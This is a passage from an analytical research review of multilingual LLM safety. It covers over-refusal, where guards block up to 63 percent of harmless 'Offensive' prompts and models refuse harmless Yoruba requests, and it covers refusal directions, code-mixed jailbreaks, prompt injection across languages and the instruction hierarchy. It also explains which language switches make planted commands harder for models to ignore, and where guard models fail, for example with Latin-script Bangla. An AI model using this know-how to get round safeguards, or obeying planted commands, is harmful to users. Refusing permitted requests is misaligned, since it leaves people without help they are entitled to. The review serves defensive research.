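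In one experiment, the researchers switched off Vietnamese harmless features in layer 19 and replaced Vietnamese harm features with Chinese ones. The share of output lines in Vietnamese fell by 61 percentage points in Qwen, compared with 5 in Gemma and less than 1 in Llama. In Qwen, the harm features of the two languages had very similar directions (similarity 0.81), and both were entangled with language.

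Upadhyaya and Sikdar call this a complete shift of language, although a fall of 61 points could leave more than a third of the lines in Vietnamese. Switching off features linked to safe answers and inserting features linked to harmful ones should make a model more dangerous, but all three models gave slightly fewer harmful answers, so the experiment is better evidence about language than about refusal.

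A control experiment shows that safety and language features can be separated even in Qwen. It repeated the swap with safety features whose directions had little in common with the language features. Vietnamese output changed by only about one point, and harmful answers fell from 19.6 to 17.2 percent. With the entangled features, they had fallen to 15.6 percent.

The contrast with Gemma may be partly due to the autoencoders, since different autoencoders can split the same hidden states in different ways. The researchers trained their own for Llama and Qwen on a mixture that included chat conversations. For Gemma they used Google's, which have a different design and come from the version of the model before instruction tuning.

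### Which features depend more on language?

The paper contradicts itself on whether harmless or harm features depend more on language. Its discussion of implications says that harmless features do in Llama and Qwen, and that refusal should therefore be harder to transfer. The detailed results suggest the opposite. In Llama's late layers, harm features were more entangled with language than harmless features in every language except English. In both models, the closest match between two languages' harmless features was also closer than any match between their harm features.

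The detailed results are the better guide because they are the actual measurements, and they also fit the earlier work on refusal directions. Harmless features predict safe answers and refusals, so they are the nearest equivalent to a refusal signal, and languages share these features more.

"Harm features" predict that the model will give a harmful answer. A model can recognise a harmful request and still comply, so language-specific harm features don't show that recognising harm depends on language.

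### How one direction can have several sources

In all three models, English safety features had the least in common with those of other languages. Yet removing an English direction from these models ended refusals in nearly every language. Since the models were the same, the difference must come from what the researchers measured.

Different features can add up to the same direction. In the two-number example, suppose two features add (3, 0) and (0, 4) to the hidden state of a harmful German request, while two different features add (1, 3) and (2, 1) for a Korean one. Both pairs add up to (3, 4), so removing that direction would cancel both. A test of the refusal direction would then find almost perfect transfer between the two languages, even though a comparison of features would find little in common.

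The same reasoning applies to neurons. Many neurons can contribute to one direction, and a model may use partly different ones for different languages. That would explain why Zhang and colleagues found that masking only the shared neurons weakened refusal without ending it. No study has traced the whole path from neurons through features to a refusal in several languages, so this explanation is an inference.

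On this reading, languages share the final refusal signal but only part of the machinery that produces it. The evidence for a shared signal is good for languages in which models already refuse reliably. In Bashkir or Yoruba, the model still responds to the signal when researchers add it, but harmful requests often produce too little of it.

Upadhyaya and Sikdar suggest that entanglement limits how universal refusal is. Wang and colleagues' results don't support this, because the English refusal direction transferred in Llama and Qwen as well as in Gemma. Entanglement may matter more to anyone who edits a model's safety features, since an edit in Qwen could also change the language of its answers.

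### What happens when one request mixes languages?

Every prompt in these studies was in a single language, so the results are only indirect evidence about prompts that mix languages. A direction that works on separate English and Hindi requests might fail when both languages appear in one sentence. Singh makes this distinction for signals of truthfulness, which persisted in Hindi text with English words mixed in. Refusal may not behave the same way, so it needs to be tested too.

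The closest study, *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations* (Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025), found much higher attack success rates for requests that mixed languages on three small models. It looked for the cause by using integrated gradients to estimate how much each word influenced the answer. This method gradually changes the input from a neutral starting point to the real text and adds up each word's effect on the output along the way.

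In one example, Mistral 7B gave a neutral answer to a loaded English question about immigrants damaging historical sites, but a hostile answer to a version that mixed Hindi and English. The influence of the word "damage" fell from 0.92 in English to 0.33 in the mixed version, which used the Hindi word "nuksan". The influence of "immigrants" fell from 0.87 to 0.41, even though that word stayed in English, while the influence of "sites" hardly changed. To compare words across many requests, the researchers ranked them by influence and scored each as 1 divided by its rank, so a word that drops from first to fourth place loses 0.75.

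Banerjee and colleagues conclude that the model no longer detects the dangerous words. But the scores describe each word's influence on the answer the model gave, and the two answers were different. A refusal depends on the words that make a request objectionable, while a compliant answer depends more on the request's other details. The fall in influence could therefore result from the failure to refuse rather than cause it. The study also doesn't measure the refusal direction.

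Work on single languages suggests that the refusal signal in a mixed request might fall between the signals in its two languages. If so, adding English to a Yoruba request should bring back some refusals, and adding Yoruba to an English request should remove some. Akinode and colleagues saw the first effect in two models, though better comprehension could also explain it.

Park and colleagues found that grammar also affects the hidden state of a mixed-language question, so the refusal signal for a mixed request may not fall neatly between the signals for the two languages. Researchers could test this by taking the refusal direction from English and using it to score the same harmful request in English, Hindi and a natural mixture of the two. They could then check whether restoring the English score also restores the refusal.

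## Why would a change of language turn text into an instruction?

When Google Translate answered a question instead of translating it, it failed to separate the instruction to translate from the text. Researchers have measured this separation, trained models to improve it and looked for it in hidden states, but mostly without varying the language. Explaining why language matters therefore requires combining their work with the results from translation systems.

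### How to measure separation

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, measured separation by moving the same command from one part of a prompt to another. Call the task *s*, the data *d* and the extra command *x*, and let *g* be the model's output for a given task and data:

separation = average difference between *g*(*s*, *x* + *d*) and *g*(*s* + *x*, *d*)

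The command is part of the data in the left-hand term and part of the task in the right-hand term. A model that joined the task and data into one text would give the same output in both cases and score 0.

Nobody can average over every possible text, so the practical test is whether the output contains a word that would be unlikely unless the model obeyed the extra command. In one example, the task is to judge whether a text about an unpopular product launch is positive or negative, and the extra command is to say what a group of crows is called. A model that obeys the extra command will almost certainly write "murder", which is otherwise very unlikely to appear.

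Suppose a model writes the giveaway word for 80 of 100 commands when they are in the task, and for 60 of those 80 when they are in the data. It ignored 20 of the 80 commands it was able to follow, so its score is 25 percent. The 20 commands it didn't follow in the task don't count. A comparison between languages would need to exclude such commands, because a model that ignores a command in Swahili may not have understood it.

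The nine models in the study, all now old, scored between 13 and 73 percent. The test was harsh because it put the data in the user's message, and developers train models to do what users ask. Marking the data and telling the model not to obey it raised GPT-4's score from 21 to 95 percent, although GPT-4 had helped write the test. The same approach raised the average for the seven open models only from 37.5 to 52.6 percent.

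### Training an order of authority

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compares a language model to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. It proposes training models to follow the more trusted source when instructions conflict. The developer's system message usually ranks highest, followed by the user's messages and then the output of tools.

One way to teach a model to ignore commands in its data is to train it on pairs of responses. For each prompt with a command in its data, Zverev and colleagues generated one response to the real task and one to the command, then trained models to prefer the first. The average separation score of the open models rose to 95.5 percent. But when the same commands appeared in the task, where the models should have obeyed them, the share they followed fell from 68 to 50 percent on average, and from 83 to 17 percent for Llama 2.

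Developers can also mark each token's rank in the instruction hierarchy more clearly. *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (2025) compares special tokens at the start of each part of the prompt, a learned vector added to every token's embedding, and signals added in the model's intermediate layers.

Some of the ranking may come from ordinary chat data. According to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), models in chat logs almost always obey the system message, so training on those logs teaches later models to trust system messages more, even if nobody intended it. One guess is that models might also learn to associate English with authority if most of those system messages are in English. This would give English commands an advantage beyond being easier to understand.

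### How models represent who is speaking

In their later work on rotated embeddings, Zverev and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise instructions from the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B. With ordinary embeddings, it misclassified 12 percent of data tokens as instructions, and 39 percent of the tokens in planted commands. Those figures fell to 5 and 15 percent with rotated embeddings.

The researchers then gave the planted commands the embeddings normally reserved for instructions and left everything else unchanged. The model obeyed the commands almost twice as often. This is good evidence that the way a model represents a command helps determine whether the model obeys it.

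Ye and colleagues studied which speaker a model attributes a text to. They put users' messages from 200 real conversations inside the labels for tool output. Their classifier, which predicts the speaker from the model's hidden states, still assigned an average probability of 76 to 88 percent, depending on the model, to the user being the speaker.

The researchers also planted one fixed command in web pages and varied the text that introduced it. The model obeyed 2 percent of the time when its hidden states for the command least resembled those for a user's text, and 70 percent of the time when the resemblance was strongest. Even a plain statement about who had written the command could change how the model represented it.

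Neither team compared languages, but a planted line in the user's own language might look more like the user in the same way.

*Visible Reasoning and Indirect Prompt-Injection Monitorability Across English, Tamil, and Tanglish* comes closer to testing this. It checks whether a model's written reasoning mentions a planted command and describes it as untrusted. But the study is very small, and written reasoning may not reflect what happens inside the model.

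### When the two instructions are in different languages

*Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) provides the best evidence on language. Moon, Hwang and Jung gave 13 models pairs of conflicting instructions, one from a more trusted source than the other, in all 36 ordered combinations of English, German, Spanish, French, Hindi and Chinese. The conflicts concerned the format of a reply, the task, a password check and the character the model should play.

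They measured how much of its normal performance a model kept:

hierarchy score = task score with the conflicting instruction / task score without it

A model that succeeds 80 percent of the time without a conflict and 40 percent of the time with one has a hierarchy score of 50 percent. The next table gives average scores for six of the models. A lower score means the less trusted instruction was harder to ignore.

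| Language of the less trusted instruction | All tasks | Translation task |
|---|---|---|
| English | 56.8% | 42.1% |
| Chinese | 57.2% | 44.1% |
| Spanish | 58.2% | 45.7% |
| French | 58.8% | 47.5% |
| German | 59.9% | 48.8% |
| Hindi | 62.3% | 49.9% |

In the translation task, the trusted instruction was to translate a passage into Korean, and the other instruction was to answer a question about the passage. The other instruction was hardest to ignore when it was written in English for the translation and formatting tasks, in Chinese for the password task, and in German for the role-playing task.

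Models were slightly better at ignoring the less trusted instruction when the two instructions were in different languages. The average gain was 3.0 points, and 12 of the 13 models improved. Most of the gain came from conflicts between a user and a tool's output, where it was about 6 points based on the published scores. The gain was under 2 points when the system message conflicted with either a user or a tool.

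Moon and colleagues suggest that a difference in language helps a model distinguish the trusted instruction from the other one. But the direction of the switch matters a great deal. By my reading of their full grid of language pairs, when the trusted instruction was in English, writing the other one in a different language raised the hierarchy score by nearly 6 points.

When the trusted instruction was not in English, writing the other instruction in English instead of the same language raised the score by only 0.4 points on average. The benefit of switching languages and the strength of English seem to have cancelled each other out.

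Unlike the separation score, the hierarchy score doesn't check whether a model could have followed the less trusted instruction. Hindi instructions may be easy to ignore partly because models are worse at following them.

Hindi also complicates the claim that each model is swayed most by the languages it specialises in. Moon and colleagues report that Chinese instructions are unusually hard for Qwen3-30B to ignore, with a score 6 percent below the average of the other five languages. That difference disappears when Hindi is left out of the average. For Llama 3.1 70B, Chinese was the hardest language to ignore by 8 points, although Meta doesn't list it among the model's supported languages.

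GPT-5 scored above 95 percent in every language. The effect of language may therefore be small in the strongest current models, which are newer than any in the study.

### Four explanations

Instructions may have the most influence in the language a model knows best, usually English. If so, an English command should work better than one in another language, regardless of the language of the surrounding text or the output.

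Another possible explanation is that any change of language marks a new segment or a new speaker. A French line below a Chinese question would look like a message from someone else, and the model might treat that person as being in charge. If so, switching from Chinese to French should work about as well as switching from Chinese to English.

The output language could also be the cause. A line already in the target language needs no translation, so the model may obey it instead. If so, a French command should work when the task is to translate into French, and an English command should lose its advantage in that task.

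Finally, the command may resemble instructions the developers used in training. In that case the exact wording should matter most, and language would matter only because translating a command changes its words.

### What the translation results rule out

In the Google Translate tests, English was both the output language and probably the best-trained language, so the results can't separate those two explanations. The reversed test, from English into other languages, failed, but the LessWrong post doesn't give the language of the command. The failure suggests that the output language matters if the command stayed in English, but suggests the opposite if the command was in the target language.

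French, German and Japanese commands failed, which counts against the idea that any switch is enough. The English command also failed when it was on the same line as the Chinese question, even though the language changed there too. Moon and colleagues found the opposite effect, with a switch making the less trusted instruction easier to ignore. But their switch was between two labelled messages, while the one in Google Translate was inside a single text.

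A narrower version of the idea is still possible. A command might gain authority by matching the language of the system's own instruction, which for Google Translate could well be English. This would fit the finding that conflicts within one language are harder to resolve. It also makes the early translation tests by Sun and Miceli-Barone harder to interpret, because they wrote their instruction to translate in English, so only the English commands matched it.

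Having nothing to translate can't be the general reason models obey a command. General-purpose models often obeyed English commands when they were supposed to translate them into Spanish. In the test with Korean output, neither instruction was ever in Korean, yet English commands interfered most. The explanation could still be right for Google Translate, whose model may behave differently because it was trained to translate.

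The failure of reworded commands supports the idea that models obey commands because their wording is familiar, which would also explain why translated commands failed. But Google's own instruction is not public, and readers found that some reworded commands did work. Familiar wording is also a poor general explanation, since models obey planted questions about crows that have nothing to do with their assigned task.

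For general-purpose models, the best-supported explanation is that they follow instructions most readily in the language they were best trained in, though the effect is modest and has exceptions. Miceli-Barone and Sun compared Czech and English attacks, but their results can't settle the matter because the published labels may be reversed. *Imperative Interference* (2026) reports that three of four models followed ordinary instructions most closely in English, but the fourth, Mistral, did worst in English and best in Mandarin. Claude Haiku always followed one instruction in English and never followed it in Mandarin.

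### The missing experiment

Existing studies each vary the language of only part of the prompt. Shi and colleagues translated only the planted command, Pulipaka and colleagues changed only the language of the document around it, and Moon and colleagues varied the languages of the two instructions but kept the translation task's output in Korean. A better experiment would vary the languages of the command, the surrounding text and the output independently.

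Five languages give 100 combinations, because the command and the text can each be in any of the five, and the output must be in one of the four that differ from the text's language. The command should have the same meaning and position every time, such as on its own line at the end. Native speakers should write each version of the command, and the researchers should first check that the model follows it when it comes from a trusted source.

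The table shows part of the design, for a model trained mostly on English. The text is in German and the output should be in French. The system's instruction is in Italian so that no command shares its language. Each cell gives the model's predicted obedience compared with its obedience to an ordinary German command.

| Planted command | Best-trained language | Any switch | Output language | Familiar wording |
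|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Higher | Higher | Same | Same |
| Spanish | Same | Higher | Same | Same |
| French | Same | Higher | Higher | Same |
| German, worded like the system's instruction | Same | Same | Same | Higher |

Each explanation predicts a different column of results. A mixed result is quite possible. Higher obedience for both English and French, for example, would mean that there were two causes. The researchers would also need to rotate the languages, in case French commands work better than Spanish ones for some unrelated reason. Further tests could put the system's instruction in the same language as the command, to see whether the match makes the model more likely to obey.

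A model's hidden states could show differences that don't appear in its answers. If a switch suggests a new speaker, a classifier like the one Ye and colleagues built should label the text after the switch as a user's. If English commands have more influence, the model should represent them more like instructions than the same commands in Spanish. If the model obeys because it has nothing to translate, it might still represent the command as data.

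Researchers would have to train the classifiers on the same texts in every role and language, or the classifiers might detect the language instead of the speaker. Researchers could then change the part of the hidden state that marks a command as an instruction and see whether obedience changes, as it did in the experiment with swapped embeddings. Anchor bias can't replace the classifiers because it measures which language a mixed-language question most resembles, not authority.

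### Why a missing refusal has a different cause

When a user asks for something harmful in Yoruba, the refusal signal may be too weak, but the model is right to treat the message as an instruction. Better separation of instructions from data wouldn't help, since the request is already where instructions belong, in the user's message. Conversely, Zverev and colleagues argue in their work on separation that training a model to reject harmful prompts doesn't address where an instruction came from.

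A test's name can hide the difference between obeying the wrong source and failing to refuse. Moon and colleagues call their password task "Safety", but a model fails it by obeying a less trusted instruction to print "Access Granted" without the right code. That failure has little to do with refusal training.

Language can also affect the two failures in opposite ways. Models tend to refuse harmful requests most reliably in English, but they often find planted commands hardest to ignore in English too. Being good at English could therefore make a model better at refusing harmful requests but more vulnerable to planted commands.

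The output language can also affect refusal. In *IndicSafeEval* (2026), a test of persuasive jailbreaks in Indian languages, telling models to reply in English raised the average attack success rate from 68.89 to 82.22 percent. The test included no document that the models could mistake for an instruction. The models may have refused less often, or they may have written clearer harmful answers in English than in the language of the request.

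A harmful command planted in a document succeeds only if the model treats it as an instruction and doesn't refuse it. Suppose a model treats 40 percent of English commands as instructions and carries out a quarter of those, refusing the rest. Suppose it treats only 20 percent of Swahili commands as instructions but carries out half of those. The attack succeeds 10 percent of the time in both languages, so counting only successes would make it look as if language made no difference. The crossed experiment should therefore use harmless commands, with a separate test for refusals.

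## What makes models behave alike across languages, and what does it cost?

Most methods for making models safer in other languages try to reproduce how models behave in English, where refusals are most reliable. Developers can train the model further, edit its weights, screen messages before the model reads them, or translate everything into English first. Almost all of this work concerns refusals rather than planted commands, for which English is a worse example to copy.

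### Training other languages to match English

A model that refuses reliably gives a safe answer a much higher probability than an unsafe one. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, measure this preference as a "reward gap":

reward gap = (log-probability of the safe answer ÷ its length) − (log-probability of the unsafe answer ÷ its length)

For Llama 3.1 8B, the average gap was 1.58 in English and 0.05 in Swahili. Harmful requests succeeded 9 percent of the time in English and 57 percent in Swahili.

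Their method trains the model until its gap in another language matches its gap in English for the same request. For each request, it minimises:

(β × gap in the other language − gap in English)²

β is a scaling constant, and the English gap comes from the model before training, so it stays fixed. A second term penalises changes to the model's hidden states for English requests, which protects its English.

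The training data consisted of only 100 requests, each with a safe and an unsafe answer, and their translations into six languages. On MultiJail, the average success rate of attacks on Llama fell from 31.9 to 6.0 percent. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method that makes safe answers more probable relative to unsafe ones, lowered the rate to 14.7 percent with the same data. Llama's maths score in the six languages rose from 40.1 to 44.7 percent, and its general-knowledge score fell by less than a point.

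The choice of English as the target matters. When the researchers used the Bengali gap instead, the attack success rate rose to 58 percent. The Arabic gap roughly halved the original rate, to 17 percent, although Zhao and colleagues write that no substitute language gave a meaningful improvement.

They also tested the ten-language mixtures that Yoo and colleagues had built. The attack success rate fell from 18.1 to 1.6 percent for Llama and from 4.8 to 1.9 percent for Gemma 2. The training included no mixed requests and left out four of the ten languages, so training on separate languages seems to carry over to mixtures. However, Gemma's drop is only from 15 successful requests to 6. The mixtures are also artificial sentences that few bilingual people would write.

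Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually*, work on the hidden states instead of the answers. They give the model the same request in ten languages, derive one vector of length 1 from each version's last token, and set the vectors side by side in a matrix. The matrix's singular values, σ₁, σ₂ and so on, measure how much of it lies along each of several perpendicular directions. If all the vectors lie along one line, only σ₁ is above zero. The researchers add this penalty to ordinary safety training in English:

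penalty = −log [exp(σ₁/τ) / (exp(σ₁/τ) + exp(σ₂/τ) + …)]

τ is a constant. With two languages and τ = 1, vectors at right angles have singular values of 1 and 1, and the penalty is 0.69. Vectors that point the same way have singular values of 1.41 and 0, and the penalty is 0.22. Training therefore pulls the versions of a request together. It needs translated requests but no translated answers, which helps with languages such as Kurdish and Pashto, where good answers are scarce.

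The table shows results for Qwen2.5 7B.

| Measure | Original | English safety training (DPO) | With the penalty added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, English | 93.3% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| Safe answers, Swahili | 6.1% | 7.2% | 92.8% |
| Safe answers, Kurdish | 12.2% | 17.2% | 97.2% |
| Attack success, five languages in the training | 17.3% | 10.5% | 0.7% |
| Attack success, five other languages | 8.1% | 3.6% | 0.5% |

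The gain in Swahili is probably smaller than it looks. The original model gave safe answers to only 6 percent of Swahili requests in one test, yet attacks in Swahili succeeded only 31 percent of the time in the other test. The first test probably counts muddled answers as unsafe, so part of the improvement may come from clear refusals replacing nonsense. The five languages outside the training were also a fairly easy test. Only Javanese is low-resource, and English safety training alone had already cut its rate from 10.2 to 4.1 percent before the penalty lowered it to 0.3.

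The penalty lowered Qwen's score on multilingual exam questions from 55.2 to 52.7 percent but raised Gemma 2's from 49.3 to 54.6 percent. Applying the penalty to a middle layer of Qwen instead of the last one preserved the exam score better but improved safety less.

A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on all these safety tests. The usefulness tests consist of exam questions, maths and chat, so they could easily miss a model that had started refusing harmless questions, such as how to kill a computer process.

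Other work supports training in several languages. Krasnodębska and colleagues ran DPO experiments with a dataset in 12 European languages and found that English training alone didn't make models safe in the other languages, even for the same categories of harm. Multilingual training could improve safety without lowering general-knowledge scores. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) trains only the small set of weights most involved in safety, and reports a lower average attack success rate than the methods it was compared with.

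### Why safe examples made some models less safe

Distillation trains a student model to imitate the answers of a stronger teacher model. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected the answers of OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 risky prompts in ten languages and trained three open models on them. All three then gave harmful answers more often on MultiJail.

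| Student | Attack success before | After training on all answers | After training on simple refusals only | Maths score before | Maths score after training on all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% | 70.4% | 62.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% | 60.6% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% | 92.1% | 87.5% |

Llama's increase was small enough to be chance, but the other two held up when the researchers repeated the training.

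The best-supported cause is the kind of answer the teacher, o1-mini, gave. One model classified a third of these answers as careful responses close to a harmful subject, such as a discussion of controversial history, rather than plain refusals. A student might learn from them to engage with risky requests without learning where the teacher would stop. When the researchers kept only the simple refusals, Llama and Qwen became safer than at the start, and Gemma's increase shrank. The cleaned set was also much smaller, so a random set of the same size would be a useful comparison.

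Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss of safety mainly to "catastrophic forgetting", in which narrow training erases what a model knew, citing the lower maths scores. But maths scores fell about as much when Llama and Qwen became safer, so the forgetting that hurt their maths can't be the main reason they lost safety. The researchers also suggest that students magnify the teacher's weaknesses, but no experiment in the study isolates that effect.

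The training did not include Swahili. Before it, Qwen gave invalid answers to 87 percent of the Swahili requests. Afterwards, it gave fewer invalid answers and correspondingly more harmful ones. Qwen had seemed safer before because it misunderstood the requests, as with the Igbo requests in *TukaBench*.

The same problem appeared when Bu and colleagues tried an older distillation method for comparison. The method raised Gemma 2 9B's attack success rate from 4.4 to 20.2 percent in the training languages and cut its English exam score from 74 to 52 percent. However, *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports better safety in ten languages, including Swahili and Javanese, after training on only four of them. Distillation can therefore improve safety, but training a student model on safe answers does not guarantee that it becomes safer.

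### Editing the weights directly

Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, avoid a training run altogether. They look for neurons whose activity differs most between harmful and harmless requests. Amplifying the English safety neurons reduced harmful answers in several languages, but the effect varied widely, and low-resource languages shared fewer of these neurons with English. The researchers therefore calculate a change to the neurons' weights, Δ*W*, that makes harmful requests in other languages produce the English pattern of activity. It minimises:

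‖*X*_harmful Δ*W* − *D*‖² + γ‖*X*_harmless Δ*W*‖² + λ‖Δ*W*‖²

*X*_harmful and *X*_harmless are the neurons' inputs for harmful and harmless requests, and *D* is the change in activity needed to match English. The second term discourages any effect on harmless requests, and the third keeps the edit small. This method changes the model once, whereas CANVAS shifts hidden states towards English every time a model answers.

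Suppose there is one weight, and a harmful Bengali request gives the neuron an input of 2. To raise the neuron's activity by 1, the weight must increase by 0.5. If harmless requests give an input of 0, the edit doesn't affect them. But if they also give an input of 2, and γ is 1, the best compromise is an increase of 0.25 (ignoring the third term), which raises the neuron's activity by 0.5 for both kinds of request. The edit can leave harmless requests unaffected only if the model already represents them differently from harmful ones. In Amharic, models often failed to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones that sounded dangerous.

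The test used 313 harmful requests in each language. For Qwen2.5 7B, unsafe answers fell from 98 to 60 in Bengali and from 48 to 24 in Hebrew. For Llama 3.2 3B, they fell from 110 to 65 in Bengali but rose from 39 to 46 in Hebrew, a rise that could be due to chance. Reward-gap training worked better on Qwen, leaving 25 unsafe answers in Bengali, and the two methods together left 11.

Maths and knowledge scores barely changed for most models. But the result depends heavily on the choice of harmless examples. With one poor choice, the maths score of the smallest Llama model fell from 18.6 to 0.1 percent and its attack success rate rose from 28 to 69 percent. Earlier edits to Qwen's safety features had also changed the language of its answers, and these scores might not reflect such a change.

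Liang and colleagues call their test "zero-shot" because the test requests were new, but they had already translated the examples for the edit into the target languages. Each request was in a single language, so the results are little evidence of how models handle messages that mix languages.

### Screening what the model reads

A guard model is a classifier that checks a message before the assistant sees it. The simplest kind only measures how closely the message resembles known attacks. In *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026) store 13,811 English jailbreak prompts as vectors, using a model that gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors, whatever their language. The filter blocks a message if its cosine similarity to the nearest stored prompt is above a threshold.

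The tests covered English attacks and their Russian, Chinese and Arabic translations, but not messages that mix languages. With a threshold meant to block at most 1 percent of harmless messages, the filter caught 79 to 88 percent of translated attacks that followed familiar templates. On the most varied set of harmful requests, it caught only 5 to 6 percent of the translations and 3 percent of the English originals, so the main weakness there was the variety of requests, not the language.

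The study also reports that the filter prevented 96 percent of successful jailbreaks on another benchmark. This probably required a much looser threshold, because the strict one caught only 20 to 26 percent of the attacks in that set. In a separate test on the same benchmark, the filter caught 98 percent of English attacks but also blocked 80 percent of harmless English messages and 29 to 55 percent of harmless translated ones.

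Trained guard models handle mixed text better, though some do so better than others. *PolyGuard* (2025) introduces guards trained on 17 languages and compares them with others by F1, a score out of 100 that falls when a classifier misses harmful requests or flags harmless ones. One of the new guards scored 94 on the English versions of Yoo and colleagues' requests and 89 on the ten-language mixtures. An older guard, MD-Judge, fell from 91 to 50, while Llama Guard 3 stayed at 80. On a second set of requests, the new guard scored 88 in English, 83 in translation and 85 on mixed text, so mixing lowered its score less than full translation did.

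Writing a prompt in a different alphabet can affect a guard's judgment more than mixing in words from other languages. In *BanglaShield*, Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues (2026) made two more versions of each of 2,049 Bangla prompts. One replaced about 40 percent of the words with English, Hindi or Urdu, and the other kept the Bangla words but spelled them in Latin letters, as many Bangla speakers do online. The table shows the share of unsafe prompts that each guard passed as safe.

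| Guard | Bangla script | Mixed languages | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3% | 60.1% | 51.8% |
| PolyGuard | 32.7% | 35.2% | 60.4% |
| IndicGuard | 30.3% | 32.3% | 62.9% |
| Six general-purpose models (average) | 47.0% | 49.1% | 63.4% |

Mixing languages raised the miss rate by only two or three points, while Latin spelling nearly doubled the misses of the two better guards. A program made both versions and nobody checked them, so real messages might give different results.

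Kabir and colleagues trained a small classifier on all three forms, and it missed at most 1 percent of unsafe prompts. That figure probably overstates how well the classifier detects them. Of the 698 safe prompts in the test, 576 are customer complaints that the researchers built from product reviews using fixed templates. The unsafe prompts come from safety datasets, so a classifier could do very well just by recognising the templates.

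Muhtadi and Tazwar's defence against planted commands checks English and Bangla documents with a small language model and a count of short character sequences. It caught 89 percent of attacks, yet the average attack success rate fell by only about 10 points in English and 6 in Bangla. This is probably because the system adds a security notice to the assistant's instructions without blocking the suspicious document, so the assistant may still obey the planted command.

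The best detector in the study wrongly flagged about 11 percent of harmless texts. That rate is calculated using the share of attacks among the test texts, which must have been 71 percent because a simpler detector flagged every text as an attack and was right 71 percent of the time. In an inbox where one email in a thousand contains an attack, more than 99 percent of the best detector's warnings would be false. The study covers only two languages, and each test document was in just one of them, so it doesn't show how well the detector would work on a Bangla email containing an English command.

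### Translating everything into English first

Translation lets a model or a guard work in the language it handles best. Alanova and colleagues cite research on toxic language in which translating text before classifying it worked better than using a multilingual classifier, especially for low-resource languages.

Translating prompts into English may also help when they mix languages. *Going PLACES* (2026) collected mixed-language requests for image generators and checked them with a guard called ShieldGemma, both as written and in English translation. The guard flagged 2.13 percent of the requests only in translation. It passed more than 90 percent of requests in either form, so these extra flags would be over a fifth of everything it flagged in English, though some may be false alarms.

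Liang and colleagues warn that translating a message takes extra time and may change or remove its harmful intent. Translation also causes problems for bilingual users. If a student asks in English for help with the grammar of a Korean paragraph, translating the paragraph into English removes the mistakes the student wanted to fix, along with the clues the assistant needs to choose a language for its reply.

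Translating foreign prompts back into English can preserve the task without fully closing the gap in attack success. It removed only about half of the gap that Hofman and colleagues had found between those prompts and the English originals.

The translator may itself obey instructions in the text, as Google Translate did. An attacker could then control the "translation", and the assistant would have no original to compare it with. A system built only for translation is safer than a general-purpose model, although fine-tuning for translation did not stop every attack.

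An accurate English translation could make a model more likely to obey a command hidden in the text. Llama 3 mostly ignored Arabic commands hidden in research papers but followed English ones, so translating the papers first could have made the attack work. None of these studies tested this, but the result suggests that translating into English could restore refusals of harmful requests and also make prompt injection worse. A developer could reduce the risk by giving the guard a translated copy to check and the assistant the original.

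### Harmless messages that get blocked

Stricter screening also blocks some requests from bilingual users who mean no harm. In tests by Kabir and colleagues, the six general-purpose models complied with 36 percent of harmful requests in Bangla script. Putting PolyGuard in front of them cut this to 20 percent, and IndicGuard cut it to 17 percent. But the guards also blocked up to 63 percent of prompts labelled "Offensive", which may be insulting or provocative but don't ask for harmful help. The researchers think such prompts deserve a useful answer.

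The 63 percent may overstate the problem. The researchers labelled prompts by their category in the original datasets, without checking each one, and put all of MultiJail's bullying and adult-content requests under "Offensive". Some of those may be real requests for harmful help. A gentler option, having each model screen its own input, blocked 5 to 29 percent of the "Offensive" prompts but reduced harmful compliance by only about 5 percentage points.

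The customer complaints are closer to everyday use. When the six models acted as classifiers, they mislabelled 0.2 percent of the complaints in Bangla script and 1.0 percent of those in mixed languages or Latin letters. The second rate is five times as high, but still very low. However, complaints about broken products are easy to recognise as harmless. A mixed-language question about medicines or self-defence would be a harder test.

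Even without a guard, people can fail to get a useful answer. The six models responded appropriately to 78 percent of the "Offensive" prompts in Bangla script and in mixed languages, but to 63 percent in Latin letters. One of them, Command A+, fell from 71 to 25 percent, apparently because it didn't understand the text.

Safety training could add to these failures in languages where refusals are already unreliable. Qwen2.5 7B already refused many harmless requests in Yoruba, so a lower attack success rate there could mean either that a model had learned to recognise harm or that it was refusing more requests of every kind.
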